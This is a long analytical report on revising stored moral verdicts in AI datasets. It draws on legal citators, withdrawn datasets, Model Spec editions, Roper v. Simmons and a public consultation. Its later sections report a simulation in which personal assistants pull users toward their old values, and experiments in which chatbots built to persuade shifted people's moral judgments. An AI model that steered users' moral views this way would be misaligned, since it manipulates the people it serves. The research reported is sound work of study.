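The choice between annulling a verdict (treating it as never valid) and abrogating it (ending it from a given date) matters to anyone who uses the data to study past moral views. If a maintainer annuls every outdated verdict, people in 2019 will appear to have held the views of 2028. If the maintainer abrogates them all, labels that workers clicked by mistake will remain as evidence of past morality. To choose correctly, the maintainer needs evidence from the time, such as other votes on the same case or an old survey.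 Such evidence may not exist where a single worker supplied the only label, and it would then be safer to end the verdict from the date of the new evidence and record the reason as unknown.

### Warning users about overruled cases

Someone who finds an old entry needs to know whether a later one has replaced it. Lawyers check this with a citator, which lists the later decisions that cite a case and indicates whether any of them overruled or limited it (Jenkins Law Library, *Federal Caselaw*). Shepard's was the only comprehensive citator until the late 1990s (Jones, 2020). KeyCite is now also widely used, and Bloomberg Law offers a third, BCite. Teams of legal editors read new decisions, label how each one treats the cases it cites, and put coloured flags on the cases that have lost authority.

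The labels are often wrong. In 2018, Paul Hellyer compared the three services on 357 citations that at least one of them had labelled as negative. Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative citations, and BCite did so for more than two-thirds. All three agreed on negative treatment in only 53 of the 357, or about 15%, according to the legal research blog beSpacific.

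Hellyer's sample left out the many citations that no service considered negative, so a lawyer who looks up a random case doesn't necessarily have a one-in-three chance of being misled. But it also left out any negative citation that all three services missed, so the real rate of misses could be higher. Niedringhaus (2019) points out in *Is it a “Good” Case?* that one misidentified case can also cause errors in the labels of others.

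Legal editors have to interpret rulings to judge whether a precedent still holds, because a court can undermine one without saying so. A repository of moral verdicts could avoid much of this interpretation if its review panel entered the old verdict's number in the record of the new one. A program could then flag the old verdict automatically.

Someone would still need to search by hand for related entries that the panel didn't name. Because the citators often disagree, it would be sensible for two people to search separately and compare their lists.

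### Withdrawn data that stays in use

A flag helps only people who consult the flagged copy. A dataset's maintainer can't alter copies that developers have already downloaded, and those developers may never check for a new edition.

After objections from the public and researchers, the creators of DukeMTMC (surveillance video from a university campus) and MS-Celeb-1M (photographs of faces) withdrew both datasets. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises an article on research by Peng and colleagues, which found that such datasets continued to circulate. Hundreds of papers relied on results from systems trained on the data. Users ignored the warnings that came with some of the datasets, and datasets derived from them omitted the warnings.

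Those collections contained images, and the objections were mainly about privacy, so the rate at which people kept using them may not apply to moral verdicts. But the problem extends beyond faces. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that withdrawn datasets quite often remain in use, even in peer-reviewed papers, and that researchers can be unsure whether a dataset is still acceptable. It recommends that sites hosting datasets assign a new version number whenever a file changes, name a person responsible, and keep a permanent page that explains any withdrawal.

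That would help people who return to the site, but it wouldn't change copies in other datasets, such as the Social Chemistry 101 verdicts in the Commonsense Norm Bank. If the maintainers of Social Chemistry 101 annulled a rule about cannabis, any copy in the Norm Bank would remain there without a flag, and Delphi would retain whatever it had learned from that copy.

For a revision to reach the copies, each derived collection would have to store the identifier and edition of every entry it borrowed. Researchers can already trace retracted papers this way because papers list their references. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) links 39,449 retracted papers to the work that cites them, directly or through other papers, in a database of about 210 million publications. It also mentions a study in which some authors resisted when told they had cited retracted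 work. Developers have more reason to resist, since retraining a model costs far more than correcting a footnote.

In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues proposed a standard procedure for withdrawing datasets. As *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) summarises it, the people withdrawing a dataset explain their reasons, plan for any harm the removal may cause, publish a timeline, and let users appeal. They also set rules for later access, usually allowing it only for research, legal or historical purposes. Finally, publishers ask authors to confirm that they haven't used a withdrawn version.

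Restricted access suits moral verdicts well, because historians and investigators need the old editions and chatbot developers mostly don't. The check on authors would catch an academic who tests a model against outdated verdicts, but not a company that trains on them and publishes nothing.

Some datasets have no maintainer left to withdraw them. For these, *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) suggests that outside bodies keep public lists of datasets to avoid, with a report on each. It also allows for an update that removes only the faulty annotations. For a norm dataset, this is usually better than withdrawing the whole dataset, because its verdicts about theft can still be sound even if a few thousand about drugs are bad.

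### How developers record their revisions

Dataset makers can describe such arrangements in a "datasheet", which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2021 should accompany every dataset. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) lists maintenance among a datasheet's main parts, alongside the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, recommended uses and distribution. Datasheets and similar documents are now common, according to *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). For a collection of moral verdicts, the maintenance part should at least state who can correct an entry, where to find earlier editions, and when people last judged the cases. The datasheet should also be dated, because it can go out of date too.

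AI companies keep some of the clearest revision histories for documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec contains principles and example replies rather than crowd verdicts. OpenAI published a first draft in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and has revised it repeatedly since, partly in response to a public survey. The table lists five recent editions, based on the release notes and, for the last one, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

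| Edition | Some of the changes |
| --- | --- |
| 12 September 2025 | new ranking of whose instructions take priority; principles for models that act on a user's behalf |
| 27 October 2025 | guidance on delusions and mania; a section on respecting users' ties to other people |
| 18 December 2025 | principles for users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | clearer rules on relationships with teenagers; removal of outdated guidance for older models |
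| 29 October 2026 | reorganisation around five values; removal of most detailed guidance on style; a principle of following relevant social norms |

Old editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* remain online. *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of 27 October 2025, has its own dated page, so readers can compare it with the current text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that published rules constrain change because anyone who changes them must do so explicitly.

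OpenAI's removal of guidance in August 2026 resembles an abrogation. The removed guidance probably included advice from earlier editions that models show their working before answering hard calculations. OpenAI explained in March that newer models learn to do this without being told, so the advice had been right for older models but was no longer necessary.

A summary of changes can be less informative than the two texts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the October 2026 edition with its predecessor and found that "Love humanity" and "Be curious" no longer had their own sections. OpenAI had described this as deleting style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. Readers can debate this only because the old wording is still available. A maintainer who summarises a revision of moral verdicts as "minor corrections" should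 expect similar disputes and publish the old and new entries side by side.

Dated editions of the Model Spec still don't show what a particular model learned. OpenAI says training may lag behind the document, and it usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. When GPT-5.6 Sol began to reach users on 9 July 2026, the latest edition in the release notes was from December 2025, and the next came out in August. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI trained the model towards the December text, a draft of the August text, or some of each. OpenAI could settle this by naming an edition in each model's documentation.

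Keeping dated versions would also make old models easier to assess. OpenAI has published a chart of how well successive models comply with its Model Spec, and acknowledges that older models score slightly worse because it measured them against newer policies. Testing each model against the edition in force at its release would remove that effect. Testing them all against the newest edition is still useful for someone choosing a model today.

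Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models is a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. If he is right, old editions of a constitution may be harder to use for explaining a particular answer. A reader who sees that a company has deleted a rule about side effects can predict roughly what will change, but it is much harder to predict how a reworded passage about good character would affect the answer to the parent who uses cannabis.

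The newest edition of OpenAI's Model Spec introduces some of this difficulty too. A model that follows relevant social norms should answer the parent differently if those norms change, even if OpenAI doesn't change the text. To reconstruct the answer, an investigator would need the edition of the document, the version of the model, and a dated record of the norms.

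## Who decides that a verdict is out of date

So far, a review panel has overruled, suspended and restored the cannabis verdict, but nobody has asked who sits on the panel. There are at least six candidates, including the model itself.

| Who decides | What they know | Why they might have the right to decide | How they tend to go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the dataset's curators | how the verdicts came about | they published the collection and answer for it | they rely on their own views, or never look |
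| the original community | how its members judge now | the verdict claims to represent them | the members have changed, and the keenest count for most |
| a random panel of the public | current opinion, if the panel is large | the norm is theirs | they may not know the facts, and vivid details sway them |
| an expert board | the facts and likely consequences | training, and appointment by a profession | they protect the profession's habits and income |
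| the company running the system | how people use it and what has gone wrong | it owns the system and is responsible for it | it responds to commercial and political pressure |
| the model | text from many periods | none | it repeats old attitudes, and makes the same mistake for everyone |

Being able to tell that a verdict is out of date doesn't give someone the right to decide that it is. A dataset's curator may be the first to notice but has no claim to speak for the public. Randomly chosen panelists have a better claim, though they may never have heard of the dataset.

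### Curators and communities

Curators are well placed to correct records, but they have less authority to decide whether a verdict is right. They can cancel a verdict that came from a misclick, or add the state where the parent lives, without taking a view on cannabis.

The creators of Delphi, the model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, took on that second job when they presented its answers. As *A Word on Machine Ethics* points out, their paper bolded answers if three of its authors thought them approximately correct. One bolded answer was that you shouldn't drink coffee if you're pregnant. The authors listed no medical training, and researchers disagree about whether moderate amounts do any harm. Delphi was also supposed to describe what people think, so the proper check was to ask people.

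If an entry records how r/AmItheAsshole judged a case, the original community has the best claim to decide whether the verdict is out of date. But the forum has grown so fast that most of the people who answer will be new, so a maintainer can't really ask the same community again. A maintainer who wants the community's current view should record it as a new verdict from a different group of people.

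Some volunteers and paid workers also contribute more than others. Feng and colleagues assigned cases to crowd workers at random but let them take on extra ones for extra pay. That is a sensible way to clear a backlog, but if people decided which verdicts to retire under the same arrangement, those with the most spare time would have the most influence. A cap on the number of cases per person would limit this.

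### Counting states in *Roper v. Simmons*

Judges have had to decide whether a country's moral opinion has changed. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man sentenced to death for a murder he committed at 17. The U.S. Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and the Court interprets that phrase according to society's "evolving standards of decency". A punishment can therefore become unconstitutional because people come to reject it.

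In *Stanford v. Kentucky* (1989), the US Supreme Court allowed executions for crimes committed at 16 or 17. It used state laws as evidence of public standards. Of the 37 states with the death penalty, 22 allowed it for crimes committed at 16 and 25 for crimes committed at 17, so the Court found no national consensus against these executions.

By 2005, 18 states kept the death penalty but exempted offenders under 18, and another 12 had no death penalty. Justice Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, counted all 30 as states that prohibited the juvenile death penalty. Justice Scalia objected that the 12 shouldn't count. He compared consulting them to including the Amish in a consumer survey about electric cars. A state that executes nobody, he argued, has expressed no opinion on whether young offenders deserve special treatment.

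The table applies both methods to both years, taking the 13 states outside the 37 as having no death penalty in 1989.

| States that forbade execution for a crime committed at 17 | 1989 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| as a share of states with the death penalty (Scalia) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 18 of 38 (47%) |
| as a share of all states (Kennedy) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

Opposition grew by 15 points under one method of counting and by 10 under the other. But only Kennedy's method shows a majority opposed in 2005, and it would already have shown an even split in 1989. Much of the difference between the two decisions therefore came from how the Court counted.

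The right method depends on the question. If the question is whether a state may execute this person, a state that executes nobody has clearly answered no. But Scalia has a point if the question is whether people under 18 deserve an exemption that adults don't get. A panel reviewing the cannabis verdict would face the same choice over someone who thinks all cannabis use is wrong. Her vote counts if the entry records whether the parent's conduct is acceptable, but it doesn't show whether she thinks parents should meet a stricter standard than other adults.

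Kennedy also relied on the direction of change. Five states had abandoned the juvenile death penalty since 1989, and none had brought it back. Scalia replied that only four had done so through their legislatures, and that Missouri and Virginia had passed laws setting the minimum age at 16. He added that offenders under 18 received 3.4% of death sentences between 1990 and 2003, up from 2.1% between 1982 and 1988. Scalia's criticism seems fair on this point, because four or five states are a small sample from which to infer a trend.

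### The judges' own opinion

Kennedy held that, after the count, the Court must use its own judgment to decide whether the punishment is excessive. He argued that people under 18 are less mature, more open to pressure from others and less settled in character, so the law can't reliably class them among the worst offenders. In 1989, he had joined an opinion that "emphatically" rejected any role for the Justices' own judgment.

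Scalia thought this second step contradicted the first. He argued that judges should say what the Constitution means if it sets a fixed rule, but that if the rule follows society's standards, they should find out what those standards are rather than supply their own. He asked by what right "nine lawyers" could act as the conscience of the nation.

As with *Lawrence*, the objection is strongest for stored verdicts that are presented as reports of public opinion. A panel could answer it by storing the survey result and its own view as separate entries, each labeled with its source.

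Justice O'Connor, who also dissented, said that as a legislator she would be inclined to support a minimum age of 18 for the death penalty, but as a judge she found the evidence of a national consensus inconclusive. A panel member could likewise see nothing wrong with the parent using cannabis in the evening and still vote to keep the old verdict, because no survey shows that opinion has changed.

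Scalia quoted O'Connor's explanation, from a 1988 case, of the danger of acting too early. In 1972, abolition laws and a halt in executions might have suggested, wrongly, that Americans had rejected the death penalty for good. If the Court had banned it then, state legislatures probably could not have brought it back. *Roper* likewise prevents states from allowing the execution of offenders under 18, so counting state laws can no longer show whether opinion has reversed. A repository's maintainers can avoid this problem by continuing to survey people after they overrule a verdict.

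The Missouri Supreme Court was the first court to declare *Stanford* out of date. In 2003, it set aside Simmons's death sentence because it thought a national consensus had formed since 1989, although only the US Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. The Justices upheld the result, but O'Connor worried that lower courts would take this as an invitation to reassess other precedents. Yet someone lower down will often be the first to see that a verdict no longer fits, so an annotator who notices should be able to refer the case to the panel, with her reasons, instead of having to either silently follow the old verdict or defy it.

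### The engineers' ethics board

The Board of Ethical Review of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association, has written more than 650 opinions since 1954 on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. According to NSPE, the ethics board has seven members, all licensed engineers appointed by the society's president. They interpret the code, but the society's board of directors approves changes to it.

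Some of the ethics board's verdicts on advertising went out of date when the society's code changed. In Case 64-8, the board criticised promotional language as self-praise that reflected badly on the dignity of the profession. For years the code also banned opinions about the quality of an engineer's own services, and slogans and jingles meant to attract clients. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, accused the society of restricting truthful advertising (NSPE, 2026). The society settled in 1993 and deleted the restrictions. The board then revoked Cases 81-5 and 84-2, which had treated aggressive advertising as unethical. In later opinions, the board considers whether an advertisement is truthful and complies with state registration law.

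The society marks its outdated opinions in several ways:

- **One at a time.** Case 81-5 is still published, but NSPE has put the word "REVOKED" on its text.
- **By subject.** The code once banned competitive bidding, in which engineers quote prices against one another. A court order rescinded the ban together with every opinion interpreting it, as a note in the ethics guide from NSPE (2021) records.
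- **By date.** A notice on NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 are there for historic purposes and may no longer be valid.
- **In a later opinion.** The ethics board returned to Case 64-8 to explain that changes in the law had invalidated some earlier opinions, and that engineering had also become much more commercial, as NSPE reports.

The warning by date takes the least work of these and is the least precise. It covers Case 79-6, about an engineer who advertised that he could cut a factory's heating fuel by 30% to 70% "while doubling capacity in same floor space". The code's wording on advertising changed in July 1978, so the ethics board treated the question as one it had never decided, according to NSPE. It still found the advertisement unethical. NSPE recounts in a later opinion that the main issue was whether the text was misleading or deceptive.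 The current code still forbids misrepresentation, so the reason for the verdict holds. But a reader who sees only the notice can't tell Case 79-6 from an opinion whose reasoning no longer holds. A repository would do better to use a warning by date as a stopgap until somebody has checked the entries individually.

Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist, used the ethics board's opinions in SIROCCO, a program he developed in the late 1990s. A user described a new situation in a structured language, and the program looked for similar past cases and for provisions of the code that might apply. It left the ethical decision to the user. McLaren thought that a broad provision, such as the duty to protect public safety, gets much of its practical meaning from the cases where the board has applied it.

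Those links between cases and provisions would also help a maintainer revise verdicts. When the society deletes a provision, the maintainer could search for the opinions that cite it and get a list of verdicts to review. In a collection like Social Chemistry 101, which isn't based on a code of ethics, the maintainer would first have to work out what each verdict depends on.

The engineers' record is mixed evidence for expert boards. The society's members knew far more about engineering than any judge. In the bidding case, which reached the Supreme Court in 1978, the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. That may sometimes be true, but the ban also protected engineers' fees, and the Court rejected the defence. On both bidding and advertising, the profession changed its rules only after outsiders forced it to. It made other changes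 without such pressure. For example, it removed a rule against strikes in 2001 and added a duty in 2019 to treat everyone without discrimination. On this evidence, an expert board needs outside review most where its verdicts affect its members' income.

Experts can also seem to reverse themselves when the question changes. Scalia noted that the American Psychological Association told the Court in *Roper* that people under 18 lack the ability to take moral responsibility for their decisions. In a 1990 abortion case, it had argued that 14- and 15-year-olds reason about moral dilemmas much as adults do. The two claims may be compatible, since a teenager could reason well in a clinic and badly among friends late at night. But a panel that read only one of the briefs would have formed a very different view of teenagers from a panel that read only the other.

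### Asking the public

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a public consultation on its Model Spec with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, mentioned pilot studies of about the same size.

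Participants each saw 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

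The 80% agreement is weaker support for the document than it appears. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training rather than from the text. OpenAI also chose the requests, and a different selection could have produced a different figure.

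Researchers turned the disagreements into proposals. Some only clarified the Model Spec's wording, where participants wanted what OpenAI had already intended. Others would have changed a principle, which OpenAI was less willing to do for its highest-ranking rules. Its internal reviewers accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. The company said the accepted changes would appear in the next edition, which came out about two weeks later.

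OpenAI thus made the decision, using evidence from the public. Participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the proposals as their own. OpenAI lists this among the study's limitations and concedes that a largely automated process may not give the rules enough legitimacy. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this kind of public feedback, but it doesn't seem to have published a second consultation of similar scope.

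There is a case for letting the company make the final decision. Each participant judged individual replies, and a reply that is harmless in one conversation can be dangerous in millions. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether more permissive rules could allow mass manipulation, which someone ranking four replies has little reason to think about. But that is a reason to publish the company's objection beside the public's preference, so that outsiders can judge whether the objection is sound.

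A random panel would represent a population better than OpenAI's recruits did, though it would need hundreds of members to detect a moderate change in opinion. The panel could still judge badly if the case description contained something shocking. In *Roper*, Kennedy feared that the brutality of a murder would stop jurors from giving proper weight to the killer's youth. The prosecutor at Simmons's trial had used his age against him, asking the jury, "Isn't that scary?" Scalia answered that juries rarely sentenced young offenders to death, so they evidently did consider age.

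The way a maintainer describes a case to a panel can change the panel's verdict. If the story about the parent mentions that a neighbour's child once died in a fire, more people will probably say "wrong", although the fire has nothing to do with her. The maintainer should therefore show new judges the original text and test any added detail separately.

### The company that runs the system

A company can also declare attitudes out of date without asking anyone. In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, rewrote its hate speech rules and renamed them rules on hateful conduct. The new rules allowed users to describe people as mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse" and described the recent elections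 as a cultural tipping point.

An election is poor evidence for a change this specific, because people vote for many reasons and they weren't voting on Facebook's rules about insults. The elections were also only in America, while the rules apply worldwide. And even if Zuckerberg was right about public debate, how often people make a remark doesn't show that most people approve of it. Most Americans still told Gallup in 2025 that gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable, though many of them had presumably heard politicians say otherwise.

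Meta could have defended the change on other grounds, such as the free speech argument that a platform should allow remarks most people dislike. That argument would hold whether or not attitudes had changed. Presenting a policy choice as a correction to match public opinion makes it harder to dispute, because critics then appear to be arguing with the public.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its decisions about content, responded in April 2025. It criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure, without publishing what, if anything, it had done to study their effects on human rights. It asked the company to assess those effects. But a majority of the board agreed with Meta's decisions to leave up two videos about transgender people. Meta must follow the board's rulings on particular posts but not its advice on policy, so the board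 could criticise how Meta had judged public attitudes without being able to reverse the new rules.

A developer who changes the cannabis verdict because "everyone thinks differently now" should have to cite a survey or a new round of judgments, and give its date and the population it covers. If the real reason is a complaint from an advertiser or a politician, the entry should record that.

### Leaving it to the model

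Letting a language model find and replace outdated verdicts takes the least human work. OpenAI tried something similar in its consultation. A model analysed the disagreements between the participants and the Model Spec, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. For comparison, a researcher also read the participants' answers and wrote proposals. In one conversation, the researcher realised that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. The automated method could handle many more answers, but its results depended on which model read the rules.

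OpenAI's method at least compared the proposals with human rankings. A model that relied on its own training to revise moral verdicts would have no such check. Tests by Daryani and colleagues suggest that such a model would often miss a reversal of opinion, and might report a shift in a country where little had changed. It could still be useful for listing the entries that people should review first.

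*A Word on Machine Ethics* objects to giving a model this role at all. It argues that a system that tells someone "it's wrong" is also telling her what to do, even though Delphi's creators said they were describing people's judgments. Talat, Blix and the other critics question why the average judgment should have that authority. They deny that moral questions are like guessing the weight of an ox, where a crowd's average can come close to the truth because the ox has one weight. Prejudice against Roma people is widespread in much of Europe, for example, and in some areas most people share it, but that doesn't make discrimination right.

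The critics say attitudes to slavery and homosexuality changed because people argued against the accepted view. A model built from averaged judgments repeats the majority's view and gives nobody a way to challenge it, which the critics call "populism without democracy". Nobody can be held responsible for the model's verdicts either, because the crowd workers who gave the original judgments don't control how the model uses them, and the model itself can't be accountable.

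*Can Machines Learn Morality?* defends Delphi as a research prototype that isn't meant to give people moral advice. The paper argues that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences, so leaving them ignorant of human norms isn't neutral. It also accepts that crowd judgments contain prejudice, and suggests combining them with principles imposed from above, an approach it connects with the philosopher John Rawls.

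The reply deals reasonably well with prejudice, since a principle of equal treatment could override a majority that despises a minority. It doesn't really deal with the lack of any way to argue back, since someone has to choose the principles and a person who disagrees with the choice still has no way to contest it. The disclaimer about advice is also weak protection, because a visitor who types in her own situation will probably take the answer as advice.

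The critics' point about averages depends on whether the system's answer reports opinion or makes a moral judgment, such as "It's fine." Averaging is the right way to produce a report like "In a 2026 survey, 58% of Americans called this acceptable," and a better survey could correct it. An answer of this kind leaves the parent free to disagree with the 58%.

A case repository also lets her contest a particular entry, but that helps little unless somebody has to respond. European data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions that affect their rights. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot's opinion of how she spends her evenings, but it might cover an automated decision about custody of her children.

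### Dividing the work

No single candidate has both the knowledge and the authority to make every kind of revision, so it makes sense to divide the work according to what has changed. If the parent's state legalises cannabis, a curator can update the facts of the case and ask for new judgments. If doctors learn something new about edibles and small children, an expert board should report it, and people should then judge the case with that information. If only people's attitudes may have changed, the evidence has to come from the population that the verdict is meant to represent.

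Raising a question should be much easier than deciding it. A user, an annotator or a program that spots odd patterns could report an entry, because a mistaken report takes only a little of someone's time. The panel that decides should be separate from the company and include people outside any profession with money at stake. It should also choose the population, the wording and the size of the majority it requires before it sees any new results. The Justices in *Roper* argued about which states to count when everyone already knew what result each method would give.

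The panel should also be required to answer people who dispute a verdict. If the parent disputes this one, the panel should tell her who judged the case, when and why, and whether it will ask people again. If it refuses to ask again, she should be able to appeal to someone who wasn't involved in that decision.

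## How closely verdicts should follow opinion

A panel that surveys people about the cannabis case every year has to decide how far each new result should move the stored verdict. If the verdict moves slowly, parents will keep getting answers that reflect attitudes from several years ago. If it is reset to match each survey, the answers will reflect that year's sampling error and any passing reaction to the news.

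### Choosing an update rate

Suppose the repository stores the percentage of people who accept the parent's conduct, and the panel updates it once a year with a running average:

next year's figure = (1 − *r*) × this year's figure + *r* × this year's survey.

The update rate *r* lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the survey replaces the old figure entirely, and at 0.2 it counts for a fifth of the new figure. The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers.

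Suppose acceptance rises by *v* points a year, and each survey has a random error with a standard deviation of *s* points. Part of the stored figure's error is its lag behind opinion. Each update moves the figure by *r* times this lag. After enough years, the figure rises as fast as opinion does, so *r* times the lag equals *v*, and the lag is *v*/*r*.

The rest of the error is noise. Each update keeps a share 1 − *r* of the old random error and adds a share *r* of the new one, so the variance *N* of the stored figure settles where

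*N* = (1 − *r*)²*N* + *r*²*s*²,

which gives *N* = *s*²*r* / (2 − *r*). Adding the square of the lag gives the average squared error:

(*v*/*r*)² + *s*²*r* / (2 − *r*).

The table uses *v* = 1 and *s* = 3, and its figures are rounded. An *s* of 3 is roughly the random error of a survey of 280 people.

| Update rate | Squared error from lag | Squared error from noise | Total | Typical error in points |
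| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 5.1 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 3.2 |

With these numbers, adopting every survey in full is much better than updating slowly, and an update rate of about 0.6 is better than either.

The best rate satisfies *v*²(2 − *r*)² = *s*²*r*³, so it depends on how fast opinion moves (*v*) and how much error the surveys have (*s*). Opinion on extramarital affairs has hardly moved in 25 years, and if *v* is 0.1 for that question, the best rate falls to about 0.16. Stories in Scruples have a median of eight judges. With only that many judges a year, *s* is nearly 18 points, and even the best rate, about 0.22, leaves a typical error of nearly 8 points, so no rate makes up for surveys that are too small. Because the best rate varies, a single update rate suits a whole repository no better than a single half-life does.

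The formula also assumes that opinion keeps moving in one direction. Suppose acceptance has been rising by a point a year and then starts falling by a point a year, much as acceptance of same-sex relations turned after 2022. At a rate of 0.2, the stored figure is five points too low at the turning point, so it keeps rising for about three more years while opinion falls. At 0.6, the stored figure starts falling after about a year.

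### Assistants that hold users to their past

The discussion so far has assumed that public opinion moves independently of the stored figure. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, consider what happens if AI systems also influence the people they learn from. They simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant that keeps a running average of its user's values. Each assistant updates this average using the rule above, with λ in place of *r*.

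Four things change a person's values in the simulation: random exploration, the average views of their neighbours in a social network, the assistant, and experience of the "environment". The environment is a point in the space of possible values that stands for the values that would serve people best in current conditions. It drifts slowly and sometimes jumps.

For a single user, leaving out random exploration, the model reduces to two equations:

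change in *V* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = λ(*V* − *M*)

Here *V* is the user's values, *M* is the assistant's picture of them, and *E* is the environment. How quickly the user learns from experience is *w*, and how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture is α. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", although they admit this usage may not be standard.

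If the environment moves at a steady speed *v*, the assistant ends up *v*/λ behind the user, and the user *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*) behind the environment. With the model's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the user is 40 time steps behind the environment and the assistant is 50 behind it. If the assistant had no influence, the user would be 20 steps behind.

The user has little reason to notice, because the assistant is only ten steps behind her views, and that gap stays the same however strongly the assistant pulls on them. In the simulation, people stop using an assistant only if it disagrees with them, so a user who has fallen behind keeps using an assistant that has fallen behind too. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A parent who disapproved of cannabis in 2019 might have an assistant that learned this from her and keeps offering her reasons to disapprove. She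 would probably think it understood her well.

This is a mechanism for value lock-in, the entrenchment of one period's values because AI systems keep reproducing them. It could also slow institutions down. In an extension of the model, the environment itself follows the population's average values, as laws and workplace rules might. Its speed becomes

*v* / [1 + (κ/*w*)(1 + α/λ)],

where κ is how responsive institutions are to what people think. If κ equals *w*, institutions move at half speed without the assistants and, at the default settings, at a third of full speed with them.

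The effect is clearest after sudden changes. After a large shock, a simulated population with weak assistants (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while one with strong assistants (α = 0.5) stayed far from the new environment. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second population as trapped, but the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock, and their equations imply a slow recovery. With the default values of λ and *w*, the remaining gap would eventually halve about every 89 steps with strong assistants and every 32 with weak ones. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that the model always settles down after a shock if nothing else changes. So the basic model supports the claim that strong assistants can delay moral change for a long time, but not that they can stop it permanently.

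The result depends mostly on the assumption that the environment defines the best values. Under that assumption, anything that slows people's adaptation to the environment must harm them. But if the environment moved towards contempt for some minority, the same delay would protect people. Tomašev and colleagues accept this, and mention the erosion of human rights protections as a case where an attachment to older values could help. A maintainer can survey what people think, but cannot measure which values would be best for them.

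Other assumptions have the same effect. The assistant can only pull a user towards her past values, not towards a new argument. The mathematical analysis leaves out random noise, which removes the one advantage slow updating had in the table. The population also stays fixed, although generational replacement would bring in people whose assistants had no old values to learn. The model shows how lock-in could happen, but its numbers can't be used to estimate how strong the effect would be.

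Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should weaken its pull and update faster when its user has fallen behind the environment. This works well in the simulation because the program knows where the environment is, but they acknowledge that a real system would need a substitute measure. The obvious substitute is a survey of other people, which brings back the problem of noise and passing moods.

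### Opinion that AI has already influenced

The assistant's pull is an assumption in the simulation, but experiments suggest that chatbots can change people's moral judgments. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from fixed moral rules and one that reasoned from overall consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, without help.

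The researchers used each person's answers to estimate separately how strongly that person leaned towards rules and towards consequences. The two groups had started out alike. Right after the discussions, they differed by 0.90 standard deviations on rules and 0.98 on consequences, with each group leaning more towards its chatbot's position. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73.

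Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the chatbots' principles. However, the participants had discussed the same dilemmas they later judged, so some may have just remembered their earlier conclusions. Memory of the dilemmas is a weaker explanation for the results of a second study, in which the shifts carried over to opinions about social policies.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used situations closer to those in a norm dataset, such as a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Fifty-three young people in Hong Kong rated how immoral each act was on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot meant to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral questions. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating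 fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above the middle of the scale, and for strictness if it was below. This can make chance look like persuasion, because people who happen to give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one next time anyway. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check because they covered both high and low ratings, so chance changes would mostly cancel out. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction at random would have been more convincing. They also say the effect grew over the two weeks, although the change between the second and third ratings wasn't statistically significant.

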